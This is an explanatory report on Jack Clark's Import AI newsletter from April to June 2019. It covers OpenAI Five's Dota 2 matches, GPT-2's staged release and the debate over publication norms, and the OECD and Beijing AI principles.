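# Import AI, April to June 2019: OpenAI Five, GPT-2, the OECD and Beijing AI Principles, and the deepfake hearing

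## The newsletter in spring 2019

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research and its effects on society. Its author is Jack Clark, a former technology journalist. In spring 2019 he was also the policy director of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later launched ChatGPT. From April to June, Clark published thirteen issues, numbers 140 to 152.

Between April and June 2019, an OpenAI system beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI released a larger version of its language model, GPT-2. A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It is trained to predict the next word of a text, so it can also write text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles, and a coalition of Chinese institutions published the Beijing AI Principles.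 In June, Clark testified at a US House of Representatives committee hearing on deepfakes, which are synthetic video, audio or images that show a person saying or doing something they did not.

Clark says the newsletter is meant to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. Before joining OpenAI, he covered neural networks for Bloomberg and distributed computing for The Register, a technology news site. As of April 2026, he was a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI safety and research company.

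The newsletter probably began in August 2016. Clark's *Import AI* (2017) reached issue 27 on 30 January 2017, so if it was weekly from the start, the first issue came out on 1 August. A weekly schedule is a fair assumption because Clark published the next 114 issues in exactly 114 weeks.

### The form of an issue

Most of each issue in this period consists of four to eight summaries of new research. Each summary has a headline, a joking line beneath it, a few short paragraphs on method and results, and usually a closing paragraph headed "Why this matters", in which Clark gives his opinion.

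Clark's summaries tend to be careful about details, but his headlines and closing opinions tend to claim more than those details support. The headline item in *Import AI 152* (Clark, 2019) is typical. It describes robot arms that learn to push three kinds of connector into their sockets. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes. For the USB plug, one version of the reward was whether the plug made an electrical connection. When the researchers moved the target by a millimetre, their best method still typically scored between 60 and 80%. Clark introduced the work as the first sign of superhuman performance on a real factory task, but that claim rests mainly on one of the three connectors, where the robot was more accurate than people.

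Matthew van der Merwe wrote a section on AI policy in ten of the thirteen issues (all but 142, 146 and 149). In *Import AI 140*, Clark introduced it with his standing credit line, saying that he edits the section lightly and gives "all credit to Matthew, all blame to me". Van der Merwe wrote the account of the OECD principles, for example, while Clark wrote the one on the Beijing principles.

Every issue ends with a very short science fiction story under the heading "Tech Tales". Clark's story in *Import AI 150* is an invented interview with a hacker who built software to paint artificial sunsets onto the night. Other people then found much nastier uses for it, and the hacker declines to take the blame. A list of inspirations follows each story, and the list for this one includes the arguments over "dual use" AI, which serves both good and harmful ends.

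### Clark's two roles

Clark's employer, OpenAI, competed for talent and attention with Google, Facebook and Microsoft, whose papers he summarised in the newsletter nearly every week.

Clark set news from OpenAI apart mostly by putting it under its own heading, "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", which he used in three of the thirteen issues. Issue 142 covered the Dota 2 match. Issue 144 covered MuseNet, which composes four-minute pieces of music for ten instruments, and the Sparse Transformer, a network that can find patterns in sequences 30 times longer than earlier networks could handle. Issue 151 covered his testimony to Congress about synthetic media, the general term for text, images, audio or video that AI makes or alters. Under this heading he wrote as "we" instead of as a reporter, and he asked readers to wish OpenAI luck before it opened its Dota 2 system to the public.

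Clark also disclosed when he had written a paper that the newsletter covered. In issue 147 van der Merwe summarised a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to pay for oversight by at least one of them. Clark added a note saying that he had written the paper with Gillian Hadfield, who also had a post at OpenAI.

The labelling was looser when other people's work touched on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, a choice that many researchers disputed. In issue 146 Clark reported that Hugging Face, a start-up that builds conversational software, would also hold back its larger models until OpenAI released its own. He put this under the words "Ethics in action" and did not remind readers that he was OpenAI's policy director. Regular readers would have known this, but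 newcomers might not have. In issue 150 he welcomed a video-editing paper that discussed possible abuses at length, and called such candour healthy for new norms around publication. That may well be right, but it was also his employer's position, so his praise for restraint in publishing deserves some discount.

### The run of issues

Clark published on Mondays. Clark's *Import AI 141* (2019) is dated 8 April and issue 152 is dated 24 June, and seven of the issues between them have dates that fit the weekly pattern. The pattern puts the remaining four on 1 April (issue 140), 29 April (144), 6 May (145) and 10 June (150). Clark mentions in issue 140 that he had checked a dataset's web page on "Sunday March 31st" and found it still empty, which supports the 1 April date.

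| Event | Issue | Date of issue | Place in the issue | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five Finals (Dota 2) | 142 | 15 April | OpenAI Bits & Pieces | Clark |
| Release of GPT-2's medium model | none | – | – | – |
| OECD AI Principles | 148 | 27 May | Policy section | Van der Merwe |
| Beijing AI Principles | 149 | 3 June | Opening item | Clark |
| Testimony on deepfakes | 151 | 17 June | OpenAI Bits & Pieces | Clark |

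The empty row is for the medium-sized GPT-2 that OpenAI released in May, which had 345 million parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of its size. None of the thirteen issues has an item on this release, which is surprising because Clark had covered a music generator about a week before.

GPT-2 comes up fairly often. It powered AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Clark recommended in issue 144. In issue 151, he reported that researchers connected with the United Nations had trained a different language model on 7,507 speeches to the UN General Assembly, for as little as $7.80, until it could produce passable diplomatic prose. They warned that even if OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, others might release one.

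### Company promises, soft law and a city ordinance

Two policy stories from these issues show how differently people were trying to restrain AI, and how quickly one of those attempts could collapse.

In issue 140, van der Merwe reported that Google had created an outside council to advise it on applying its AI principles. The eight members were five academics, two people from policy and one from industry, and half came from outside the United States. Van der Merwe thought this was a positive move but could not tell what power the council would have over Google's decisions.

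Google dissolved the council a week later. About 2,500 employees had signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over political positions they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBT and anti-immigrant. The appointment of a drone company's chief executive also caused anger, and a third member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google said it was "going back to the drawing board". Van der Merwe was more sceptical in the second report, in Clark's issue 141, than in the first. The council was to meet in person only four times in a year, and it is hard to see how even uncontroversial members could have learned enough about Google to supervise it.

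In issue 147 van der Merwe reported that San Francisco had become the first US city to ban its law enforcement agencies from using face recognition, though the ban was selective and partial. Van der Merwe read the ordinance as a moratorium, under which the city would need enforceable safeguards for civil liberties, meaningful public input and powers of oversight before the technology could return. The stated reason for the ban was that face recognition's likely harm to rights and racial justice outweighed its supposed benefits.

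The OECD and Beijing documents belong to a middle category called soft law, which consists of agreed rules or principles that are not legally binding but can shape later law. Van der Merwe argued in Clark's *Import AI 148* (2019) that the OECD text could have this effect, while noting that nothing in it was enforceable. Google could scrap its council quickly, but a government that ignores principles it voted for faces at least some diplomatic consequences, although much milder ones than a police department faces for breaking an ordinance.

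### Surveillance, cheaper engineering and measurement

Face recognition was one part of a wider concern with surveillance. Clark's most pointed comment on surveillance opened issue 140 and was about CityFlow, a collection of traffic video for training systems to follow cars across a city. *CityFlow* (Tang, Naphade and colleagues, 2019) describes more than three hours of synchronised footage from 40 cameras at 10 intersections, with cameras recording at the same time up to 2.5 kilometres apart. The difficult step is re-identification, recognising that a car entering one camera's view is the same car that left another's. Tang and colleagues presented the work as a contribution to better traffic management. Clark agreed that it would help with this, but objected that they had not discussed surveillance, since police and intelligence agencies would use the same methods.

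Clark offered no evidence that any agency was doing so. His technical point still holds, because a program must do the same thing to follow a car whether the aim is to time the traffic lights or to watch the driver. He returned to the subject in issue 150, summarising a survey in which the deep learning methods (those that use neural networks with many layers) all appeared to beat the older, hand-designed ways of re-identifying vehicles. Issue 151 covered a competition to track pedestrians in crowds of up to 246 people per frame.

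A second theme was what Clark called the industrialization of AI, meaning that AI systems were becoming cheaper and more standardised to build. His example in issue 149 was EfficientNet, a family of image recognition networks from Google. Engineers can enlarge such a network by widening its layers, adding more layers, or feeding it higher-resolution images. Google's researchers found that increasing all three together, in balance, works best. Their networks set a new record on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, with around a tenth of the parameters of other systems. Clark compared this to an invention moving from costly prototypes to the beginnings of mass production.

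The comparison is loose, but figures in other items support it. One example is neural architecture search, in which software designs the neural network. In 2016 one such search took 1,800 days of processing on graphics chips. Clark reported in issue 148 that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had cut this to 0.65 days, with a lower error rate on the same image test (2.56% against 2.65%). The same issue covered REPLAB, a standard robot-arm test cell from Berkeley that cost about $2,000 and had made more than 100,000 attempts to grasp objects without a major breakage. Clark's interest in such figures was partly political, because many more people can run a search if it no longer needs a data centre on Google's scale.

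Researchers were also running out of good tests, a third problem that cheaper and faster progress made worse. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, was released only in early 2018. In issue 140 Clark reported that a Stanford team had taken first place on it with a score of 83.2, and that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had passed them shortly afterwards with 83.3. The human baseline was 87.1. Three weeks later, in issue 143, he reported that researchers at New York University were replacing GLUE with a harder set called SuperGLUE. One of its tasks, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests reading comprehension that depends on some knowledge of the world, such as the fact that large objects do not fit inside small ones.

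Clark took the short life of GLUE as a sign that the field was moving quickly. It is also a sign that GLUE was too easy, and scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. He covered similar measurement problems in other issues. Issue 149 described a new test from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for programs that generate images. Two lesser-known systems did significantly better on it than BigGAN, which made some of the most striking pictures, and the scores did not correlate with those from the two established measures. Issue 150 covered a Facebook study of image recognition systems, five of them commercial products from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Their accuracy on household items was about 10% lower for the poorest homes than for the richest, a weakness that a single average score would have hidden. Clark argued that AI needed a new field of study for measurement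 and assurance, with large testing programmes for finished products as well as research systems.

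## Public tests of two OpenAI systems: the Dota 2 matches and GPT-2's medium model

In April 2019 OpenAI tested its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, in a match against the reigning world champions and then in four days of games against anyone who signed up. In May OpenAI released the medium-sized version of GPT-2 as a looser test, to see what people did with it before releasing anything larger.

### How OpenAI Five learned to play

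In Dota 2, two teams of five fight across a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their system makes about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

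OpenAI trained the system by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system practises against copies of itself. It started with random actions. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. A win that comes after 20,000 decisions gives the system little to learn from, so the researchers also rewarded smaller successes, such as collecting resources, and subtracted the rewards the other team had earned. Each of the five heroes had its own copy of the same network, which had about 159 million parameters.

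In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, the speech that opened the championship match, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had coded in how to learn and not how to play. This was nearly true, but Berner and colleagues listed several parts of the game that people had scripted by hand, including the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities.

OpenAI (2019) had expected to need new kinds of algorithm for Dota 2 and found that it mostly needed more computing. By the time of the match, training had used 800 petaflop/s-days, eight times as much as for the version that lost at The International, the game's world championship, in 2018. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Over ten months the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself.

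OpenAI's average of 250 years of play a day almost certainly counts only the days when the system was training. In the later paper, Berner and colleagues wrote that it trained for only 180 days of the ten months, because of restarts and returns to earlier versions, and 45,000 years divided by 180 days is exactly 250 years a day. Dividing by all of the roughly 300 days in ten months would give 150.

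A later experiment suggests that the extra computing, which OpenAI credited for the improvement since 2018, was only part of the explanation. During the ten months, the researchers had changed the network or the game more than twenty times, transferring the trained parameters to each new version in a procedure they called "surgery". After the match, they trained a second system from scratch, using only the final design and the final version of the game. It needed about 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against the system that had beaten the champions, which had used 800. The losing 2018 version had used about 100. Better design and a stable game to train on must therefore also have contributed a good deal to the improvement.

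### The match and the Arena

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match in San Francisco. It was the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game StarCraft II, had beaten good professionals before, but only in private.

OG played a restricted version of Dota 2, with a pool of 17 heroes instead of the usual 117. OpenAI had tried to train the system on up to 25, but with the new heroes it reached only about the 95th percentile of players, too low to face professionals. The researchers also removed the items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have made the system more complicated. It is hard to say how much these limits helped the system, but they removed most of the variety that a professional team spends years learning.

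The system also received the state of the game as numbers, whereas a person has to look at a screen and click on things to find out about them. Berner and colleagues did not think this difference gave the system a significant advantage. The system reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds people typically take to respond to something they see.

Two games are so small a sample that a team exactly as good as OG would win both a quarter of the time.

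OpenAI also reported that the new system won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 system, but acknowledged in a footnote that this figure is biased towards the new one. Valve, which makes Dota 2, regularly changes the rules and the heroes. OpenAI played the comparison games on the current version of the game, but the 2018 system had learned on an older one, so some of its defeats probably came from unfamiliar rules. OpenAI had no other way to compare systems trained on different versions of the game.

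The open games, called OpenAI Five Arena, were a better test of whether the system had weaknesses that people could exploit. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one Dota bot, but not whether they could beat the team version. From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against it. It won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams.

Of the system's 7,215 wins, 3,140 were games that the human team abandoned. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often quit when they are losing, though they accepted that a few players had probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

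Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 victories over OpenAI Five, so 13 of those victories went to teams that had already beaten it. These totals could equally come from one team with a dependable method or from several teams that each won twice. Teams also had only four days to find a weakness before OpenAI retired the system from competition. The Arena is good evidence that an ordinary team could not beat OpenAI Five by trying something odd, but weaker evidence that no reliable trick existed.

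At the Finals, OpenAI also put people and copies of the system on the same team, although it had trained the system to play only alongside copies of itself. Sheever, a Dota commentator, said of one of the AI teammates that "he believed in me". OpenAI wrote that the ease of moving to mixed teams made it hopeful about beneficial AI in general, but the impressions of a few testers are weak evidence for such a broad hope.

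Clark covered the match two days later, in issue 142, but did not mention the score or the limit on heroes. Issue 143 had no report of how the Arena went.

### Releasing GPT-2 by size

OpenAI ran the Arena on servers it controlled, so it could close the Arena on the fourth night. The order of release mattered so much for GPT-2 because OpenAI could not withdraw a language model once people had downloaded it.

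OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. Clark was one of its seven authors. About half of the model's samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. It also made mistakes about the world, such as describing fires burning under water.

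OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but it wanted to keep the number of groups who could do so small at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

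In May OpenAI turned this into a two-part policy. Under staged release, it would publish a model's smaller versions before its larger ones, leaving time between them to watch for misuse. It would also share the two largest versions privately with partners working on society's defences against such models.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters as first announced | Corrected count | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
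| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | Everyone |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Everyone |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | Partners from May, everyone from August |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | Partners from May, everyone from November |

The two columns of counts differ because OpenAI's original figures were wrong. The "345M" model of May and the "355M" model in OpenAI's later posts are the same. The last date comes from ADTmag's news report of the final release, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

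OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing the medium model in May. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the small model but substantially lower than for the full one, and it believed that many groups could already train something similar. It had also considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how much demand there was for good uses, and what signs of misuse had appeared so far. It admitted it was still uncertain about some of these. The May update put no numbers on the risk, so outsiders could not check whether it was substantially lower than for the full model.

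Along with the medium model, OpenAI published texts generated by all four versions of GPT-2, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Researchers could therefore study how to detect the full model's output without having the model itself.

People soon found harmless uses for GPT-2. In AI Dungeon, the game that Clark recommended in issue 144, the player reads a passage and picks what to do next, and the model writes both the story and the options. Another developer built a GPT-2-based tool that completes lines of code.

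### What the partners found

By August OpenAI was working with four research organisations, which studied how credible readers found the model's text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and how well software could detect its output. In its post on the August release, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University carried out the study. A person chose some of the samples that readers saw, to imitate how a real disinformation campaign might work. The result therefore reflects what a person can do with the model, which may be the more realistic threat, but it overstates how convincing the model was on its own.

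In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the medium model's credibility at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. But if a laboratory compares each model only with the one it has already released, every step can look small while the total keeps growing. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the medium one, more than four times its gain over the 774-million-parameter model.

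OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, a website with a million genuine posts would get 50,000 false alarms, compared with 100 at an error rate of 0.01%. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a chosen kind of text) made detectors less accurate. It published its detector to help other researchers, accepting that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

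Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, in California, tested misuse more directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The model could then produce synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 in this way, but gave no evidence that any were doing so.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is the closest thing to a result from the nine months, and it is hard to interpret. Few people may have wanted to misuse the model, or the versions available to them may not have been good enough. Some people may also have misused it without anyone noticing, since text carries no obvious mark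 of who or what wrote it. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Replications and objections

Staged release could gain time only if other groups did not publish an equivalent model first. Some groups cooperated. Clark reported that Hugging Face held back its larger GPT-2 model because it feared better spam-bots and "mass catfishing and identity fraud". The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the largest versions of Grover, their system for writing news articles. In August, OpenAI cited both cases as evidence that coordination was difficult but possible.

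The same post also gave evidence of how little time there was. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, published by another team that month, described a model with similar perplexity to the original on most of the test datasets. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, so similar scores mean that the two models predict text about equally well. The team had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors with technical questions and failed, which suggests that OpenAI's coordination with other groups was patchy.

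The imitation United Nations speeches that Clark described in issue 151 show that some of the risk did not depend on GPT-2. The researchers trained an older, simpler kind of language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it on General Assembly speeches from 1970 to 2015. Training took about 13 hours and could cost just a few dollars. When they prompted the model with a sentence condemning terrorist attacks in Mogadishu, it continued in fluent diplomatic language, but the text ended with the hope that the country's children would be "left alone in the process of rebuilding their societies".

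Inflammatory speeches were harder to produce because the training data had few of them, a limit that someone with a collection of hateful speeches would not face. The researchers recommended studying how such models affect human rights, monitoring AI-generated content continuously and planning countermeasures, none of which requires a laboratory to withhold anything. The experiment weakens the case for withholding but does not remove it, because a few convincing paragraphs in a single style are a much smaller achievement than GPT-2's range.

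Critics had objected to the policy from the start. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, while others thought it had betrayed its mission and should rename itself "ClosedAI". Another critic, quoted in Wikipedia's article *GPT 2*, compared the model to Photoshop, arguing that society had coped with easy photo editing precisely because everyone knew about it. That is a good argument for publicity but a weaker one for releasing the model, because GPT-2 got a great deal of publicity while OpenAI was withholding it.

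Brockman answered the critics in an interview with VentureBeat. He said the model's abilities had surprised OpenAI and that it was hard to tell what people would use it for. His main argument was that more capable models with both good and harmful uses were coming, and that laboratories needed a "dry run" at not sharing one. This defence does not depend on GPT-2 itself being dangerous, but if OpenAI was partly using GPT-2 for practice, the critics had a point about the alarm.

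In early March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and civil society groups, held a dinner at which the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the exercise. The guests had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a system that generates video or one that finds security holes in software. They doubted that one laboratory could stop a result from coming out, because others would probably reach it within months or years, so they found it more useful to ask what a delay could achieve. Computer security offered a model, in which people who find a flaw in a program tell its maker first and allow time for a fix. The comparison is imperfect, because no patch can make convincing fake text hard to produce again. Many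 guests also thought it easier to prevent harm when choosing and designing a project than after finishing it.

Van der Merwe covered the event in issue 141 of Clark's newsletter and wrote that a survey afterwards had shown consensus "across the community" on having standard norms for publication, though not on what the norms should be. The survey was much weaker evidence than that implies, because Leibowicz and colleagues had asked only 20 researchers and called the sample unscientific. The agreement was also conditional: if the field was going to restrict publication, it should do so by common rules. Some of the 20 still thought openness was best in almost every case.

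GPT-2's staged release had more influence as a precedent than as a safeguard. A writer for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said the debate it started attracted more attention than any other AI governance discussion of 2019. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations on responsible publication, named the release as one of the pilots that showed growing interest in the subject.

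*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still listed staged release as a way to publish a generative model, and described a case in which it went wrong. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and planned to release the model itself later. Someone leaked the model after 12 days. The paper estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

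## Written principles from the OECD and from Beijing

OpenAI's release policy covered its own models, but in May 2019 two much larger groups published principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. The OECD's member governments adopted theirs on 22 May, and a coalition of Chinese universities, research institutes and companies released the Beijing AI Principles three days later.

### The OECD text

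In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group to work out principles that would help people trust and adopt AI. More than 50 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society joined the group. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019: twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft and approved it in March.

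Ministers adopted the draft in Paris on 22 May. According to the OECD's press release (2019), all 36 member countries signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. Its first half consists of five principles, mostly for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in an AI system's life, from designing it to running it:

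1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as leaving room for a person to decide.
3. They should make people aware when they are dealing with an AI system, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the outcome.
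4. Systems should be secure and safe throughout their lives, even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep track of data and decisions so that others can investigate the results.
5. AI actors should be accountable for how their systems work and for following the other four principles.

The second half has five recommendations for governments. Governments should invest in research on trustworthy AI, develop the infrastructure and data-sharing that AI needs, and make it easier for systems to move from research into use, for instance through controlled trials. They should also prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate across borders on technical standards and ways to measure progress. Some of this is mild, such as the recommendation on research, under which governments need only "consider" long-term public investment.

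The OECD issued its principles as a Recommendation, which is not legally binding on its members, rather than as a Decision, which is. In the 2020 edition of the text, the OECD wrote that Recommendations have "great moral force" in practice and that it expects governments to do their utmost to carry them out. A member that does not intend to do so usually abstains. The OECD has since softened this description and now expects governments to do their "best". The only deadlines in the 2019 text applied to the OECD's own committee, which had to report on its practical guidance by the end of 2019 and on implementation within five years.

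### The Beijing text

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter of the Beijing principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, led the release. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the text, as did an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

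The coalition released the principles on 25 May 2019. Zeng's institute gives that date alongside the official text, and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), published on Sunday 26 May, reported that the group had unveiled them the day before. A German law and technology journal that reprinted the text as *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) and New America, a think tank in Washington, both dated the release 28 May. The academy may have put the principles on its website that day, but Xinhua had described them two days earlier, so that cannot have been the first release.

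The official text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), has 15 clauses in three groups. Seven cover research and development. Most of these set goals that the OECD shared, such as respect for privacy and dignity, control of risks, and systems that are as fair and transparent as possible. The last of the seven encourages open AI platforms, to avoid monopolies over data and platforms and to spread the benefits across regions and industries. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent's alliance endorsed this clause, which is striking because these companies ran some of China's largest platforms.

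Three clauses cover use. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended. People affected by a system should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data or leave the service if something unexpected happens. They should also have access to education and training that helps them adapt to AI psychologically, emotionally, and technically.

The remaining five clauses cover governance. They call for caution about applications that could affect large numbers of jobs, international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", rules that change as the technology does, and more detailed guidelines for particular fields. The final clause encourages continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

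That last clause was unusual for its time. The OECD text mentions neither kind of AI, and a group of European experts had recently disagreed about long-term risks.

### Other principles from the same spring

The European Commission had appointed those experts to write ethics guidelines. In April 2019 they published a revised version with seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- People should be able to oversee AI systems and make their own decisions.
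- Systems should be safe and technically robust.
- Developers should protect privacy and manage data properly.
- How a system works should be open to view.
- Systems should serve all kinds of people fairly, without discrimination.
- AI should be good for society and the environment.
- Someone should be answerable for the results.

In issue 143 of Clark's newsletter, van der Merwe welcomed the prominence of safety, because the previous draft had shown how controversial long-term concerns were within the group. He read the new version as a sign that the public and other stakeholders took those concerns seriously. That reading was generous, since a requirement for technical robustness also applies to ordinary systems such as medical scanners, not only to superintelligence.

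Two more Chinese texts followed, and van der Merwe covered both in issue 152. On 31 May, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which had more than 250 regular members, published a "joint pledge" on self-discipline. A research academy under the industry ministry had led the founding of the alliance, which New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge called "pseudo-official".

The pledge is more concrete than the Beijing principles in several places. In DigiChina's translation (2019), its 18 articles include commitments to let people take over a system promptly, carry out ethical reviews, develop insurance against harm, and make principles such as transparency easier to measure. But it was a draft, open for comment until 30 June, and New America could not tell whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. Van der Merwe did not mention that it was a draft.

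On 17 June an expert committee set up by China's science ministry published eight governance principles. They repeat several ideas from the Beijing text, including the warning against data and platform monopolies and the call to study risks from more advanced AI. This is probably because Zeng was one of the committee's seven members, according to New America's introduction to the principles (2019). The others included people from the online retailer JD.com and from Megvii, a face recognition company. Because the two documents share an author, their similarity is weaker evidence of a national consensus than if they had been written independently.

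### The two texts compared

| | OECD (22 May 2019) | Beijing (25 May 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared commitments | Benefit to people and the environment, dignity and privacy, fairness, transparency, safety, accountability, training, international cooperation | The same |
| Only in this text | Democratic values and the rule of law; labour rights; a way to challenge an AI system's decision; international measures of progress | Avoiding data and platform monopolies; avoiding an AI race; caution about large effects on jobs; research into risks from general AI and superintelligence |
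| Who committed to it | 42 governments, politically but not legally | The universities, institutes and industry alliance that endorsed it |
| Means of enforcement | None, apart from the OECD's reports on progress | None |

The documents differ partly because governments can promise to invest in research or retrain workers, while a group of institutes can only recommend these steps. The preamble to the Beijing AI Principles also places them within Chinese foreign policy by referring to a "community of common destiny", one of President Xi Jinping's favourite phrases.

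### The argument over vague principles

TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) argued that the Beijing text, like earlier principles from elsewhere, did too little to address how people were actually developing and using AI, and called for concrete examples in place of "fluffy, feel-good utterances we can all agree on".

The wording of the OECD text partly supports this complaint. Four of its five principles are limited to what suits the context and the "state of art". A bank could therefore follow the relevant principle and still refuse to explain why its software had turned down a loan. It could argue, and might well be right, that nobody yet knew how to explain the decisions of a large neural network.

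Ministers from all G20 members, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, met in Japan on 8 and 9 June. The G20 ministers (2019) adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's and described them as non-binding. Their annex repeats the OECD's sentence about respecting the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. China and Saudi Arabia do not hold competitive national elections, so their ministers could hardly have accepted it if they had expected anyone to enforce it.

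In the ministers' annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations, which deal with governments. Diplomats usually use "takes note of" for a text that governments have read without endorsing.

Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in The Hill that people were understandably tired of new AI principles but would be wrong to overlook the OECD's. She argued that if just a few of the most powerful OECD countries turned the principles into national policy, they might have enough influence over the multinational companies leading AI development to set a global standard.

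This is a good reply to the charge that soft law is useless, but it depends on governments later passing laws. Otherwise, a company can ignore the OECD text as easily as Google dropped its ethics council. Van der Merwe and Clark made three predictions about what would follow from the 2019 texts, which can now be checked against later events.

### Whether the OECD text became law

In issue 148, van der Merwe wrote that the OECD principles could be an important step towards international standards, because the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines had eventually formed the basis of privacy laws in the European Union and parts of Asia. The OECD had made the same comparison in the press release he linked to, so his judgement was not independent.

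The comparison also simplifies the history of privacy law, in which the OECD guidelines were one influence among several. The EU did not adopt its data protection directive until 1995, and its lawmakers presented it in the preamble as building on a 1981 Council of Europe treaty.

Part of the OECD's AI text reached European law much faster. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, five years after the Recommendation, and took its definition of an "AI system" almost word for word from the OECD. That definition determines which products the Act covers. The Council of Europe used the same definition in its convention on AI.

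The EU copied the OECD's revised definition of AI from November 2023, not the original from 2019. The original covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. It did not mention writing text or producing images, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 three months before the OECD adopted it. The European Commission borrowed the phrase about human-defined objectives for its first draft of the AI Act in 2021 and added "content" to the list of outputs. The OECD then added "content" to its own definition in the 2023 revision, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, so each influenced the other.

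The OECD revised the rest of the text in May 2024. The current Recommendation covers misinformation, intentional misuse and environmental sustainability, and asks for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that is causing undue harm. The 2019 text already mentioned the environment briefly, but someone following GPT-2 and deepfakes in spring 2019 could have pointed out that the other three were missing.

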